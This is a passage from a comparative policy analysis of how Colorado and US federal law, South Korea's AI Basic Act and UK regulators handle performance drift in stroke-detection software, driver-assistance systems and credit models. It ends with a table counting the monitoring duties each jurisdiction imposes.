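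### Colorado's law

Colorado has exempted medical devices, so the question is hypothetical there. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A magistrate judge then paused enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The state replaced the law before any court ruled on the merits.

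The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Its main duties do not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, and most of them do not apply to hospitals in Colorado, except when they use AI in employment decisions. The law therefore does not require the maker of the stroke software or the hospital to monitor the software.

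Banks have no such exemption. The 2024 act treated a bank as compliant if its supervisor already examined its AI under equivalent rules, but the new law dropped the exemptions for federally regulated entities, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. When a bank refuses a loan, it can still avoid sending a second letter by including what Colorado requires in the notice that federal credit law already requires, but it gets little other relief.

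Under Colorado's law, a developer must tell every deployer, within a reasonable time, about a "material update", meaning one likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. This includes changes to model parameters and default settings. The AI Act has no equally explicit duty. If a Colorado bank buys its credit model, the seller will have to tell it about a retraining that changes who gets a loan, though not necessarily in advance. A refused applicant can also ask which version of the model the bank used, so someone refused in March and accepted in April could find out that the model had changed in between.

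But the law does not require anyone to look for drift. If a recession makes an unchanged model inaccurate, there is no update to report. The developer must supply monitoring instructions and tell deployers if it changes the system's stated limitations, but the bank has no express duty to follow the instructions. A bank that builds its own model for internal use does not count as a developer.

The attorney general still has to finish some of the rules. In October, banking and technology groups objected to the proposed rules, partly because of possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. National banks may also argue that federal banking law preempts parts of the act, since it preempts state consumer laws that significantly interfere with the banks' powers.

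California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but are narrower in one important way, because they apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They would not cover a lending model if a loan officer understands its score, considers the other evidence and can change the result. Colorado's rules can apply even if the score only helps the officer decide.

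### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has repeatedly considered a ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president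 nor the Commission has the power to preempt state AI laws. EPIC seems to be right about the order, since a president can order lawsuits but can't repeal a state's statute. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reports that states have continued to pass AI laws.

A statute, by contrast, could preempt state laws on AI development. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. It would leave state rules for deployers in place. In November, Trahan proposed narrowing preemption further by letting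 states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

The FRONTIER Act targets companies that develop the most advanced models. But if courts read "developer" broadly, they could treat Colorado's rule on update notices as a risk transparency rule, which the Act would override. The bank would still have to explain its refusals, but it might no longer learn that the seller had changed the model. None of these proposals seems to include a federal duty to monitor credit models to replace the state rules they would override.

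### Cars: self-certification and recalls

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they do not need NHTSA's permission to sell them or change their software. Tesla could therefore have sent the update that RDW assessed in November directly to its American customers.

The main control comes afterwards. A manufacturer that determines its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and fix the problem for free. The fix can be a wireless update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention, and the owners mostly just received new software. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was good enough, and it has since done the same with Waymo's recall over school buses.

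Calling such an update a "recall" creates a public record and lets the regulator check the remedy. A manufacturer that describes the same update as an ordinary improvement avoids both. In October 2021, NHTSA challenged Tesla for not filing a recall when it sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency vehicles at night. NHTSA was already investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

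The recall system depends on someone recognising a defect, which is difficult when performance declines slowly. Drivers' complaints help if the fault annoys them enough to report it. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months. Since 2021, the agency has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. But those reports do not include the distance driven by comparable cars, so a rise in crashes may only mean that more people are using the system.

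States cannot set their own standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers the driving decisions of software like Tesla's, so states have some room to regulate them, and several license driverless cars. Colorado's AI law does not list driving among the areas it covers. Federal vehicle law also preserves more ordinary liability claims than *Riegel* does for medical devices, because complying with a federal standard is not by itself a defence.

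### South Korea: sector compliance counts

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as medical devices, transport and loan screening. The company responsible must manage risks, be able to explain the results as far as is technically possible, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records of these measures.

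Under Article 34(3), the Act treats these duties as met if a company has taken equivalent measures under another law, in the way a presidential decree specifies. The EU is trying to do something similar through Article 2(13) of its AI Act, but the Commission must first decide which duties to limit.

The Korean Act has no counterpart to the EU's test for a substantial modification, so device law alone decides whether a retrained version of the stroke software needs a new review. The sensible reading is that sector compliance counts only while it lasts. A maker that released an update without a required approval would break device law and, on that reading, could also lose the benefit of Article 34(3).

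The disadvantage is that weaknesses in device law can carry over into the AI law. If the device regulator accepts a risk plan that relies on complaints, and that plan counts as equivalent, the AI Basic Act adds no duty to compare alarms with diagnoses. The Act regulates companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a hospital that only uses the stroke software to treat patients is probably a "user" with no duty to send the maker its results.

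In practice, the Act may not apply to the stroke software. When it took effect, the government indicated that few existing products were high-impact and gave self-driving cars as the main example. The government also considers whether a person makes the final decision, as a radiologist does with the stroke software. Enforcement is light for now, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) and a government promise not to impose fines for at least the first year.

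### The United Kingdom: regulators on their own

The medicines regulator, the MHRA, supports advance approval of changes, but so far mainly through guidance. In October 2023, it joined the FDA and Canada's regulator in publishing five principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users and maintained over the product's whole life. The MHRA has said it wants to bring such plans into British device law, but they do not seem to have a firm legal basis there yet.

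The UK has moved faster on monitoring. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had to follow a detailed monitoring plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. The MHRA also runs a test scheme, the AI Airlock. One of its first projects, from the company Newton's Tree, concerned a service that monitors AI products in hospitals for drift. In England, the mandatory health-service standard DCB0160 requires organisations to manage the clinical risks of the IT systems they use. The standard is not specific to AI, but it gives hospitals the kind of continuing responsibility that the EU would partly lose if it moved devices to Section B.

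The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the clearest monitoring rule of any law discussed here. It makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised self-driving vehicle behaves and for ensuring that it keeps meeting the safety test for authorisation. The government must monitor how these vehicles perform and publish a report every year. It can demand information, fine the company, or suspend the authorisation, and special inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. The government's monitoring duty would suit slow drift well, because it covers general performance as well as individual crashes. But the government planned to have the full system running only in the second half of 2027, and the Act does not cover driver assistance like Tesla's.

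The banking regulator's SS1/23 covers lending models at only some banks. Other lenders must still follow equality and data-protection law, but neither specifically requires them to test a model for drift.

In July 2024, the UK government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It has since put off a dedicated AI bill. Even the law it described would have done little about a stroke program or a credit model, because it was meant for the small number of companies that develop the most powerful models.

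### How many duties a drifting system meets

The table counts duties to watch for or act on declining performance, whether they come from sector law or from a general AI law.

| System | United States | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke software | One: the maker handles complaints and reports harm under federal law, but usually need not measure accuracy | One in practice, because device law can count towards the AI Basic Act | One for the maker under device law, with a separate general duty for English hospitals |
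| Driver assistance | One: the maker must recall cars with a safety defect | Probably one, under vehicle law, because the driver remains in charge | One, under vehicle approval rules |
| Credit model | None that is binding: federal guidance expects monitoring, and Colorado requires only notices and reviews of individual decisions | Two, unless financial rules count as equivalent | One for banks under SS1/23, none specific to models for other lenders |
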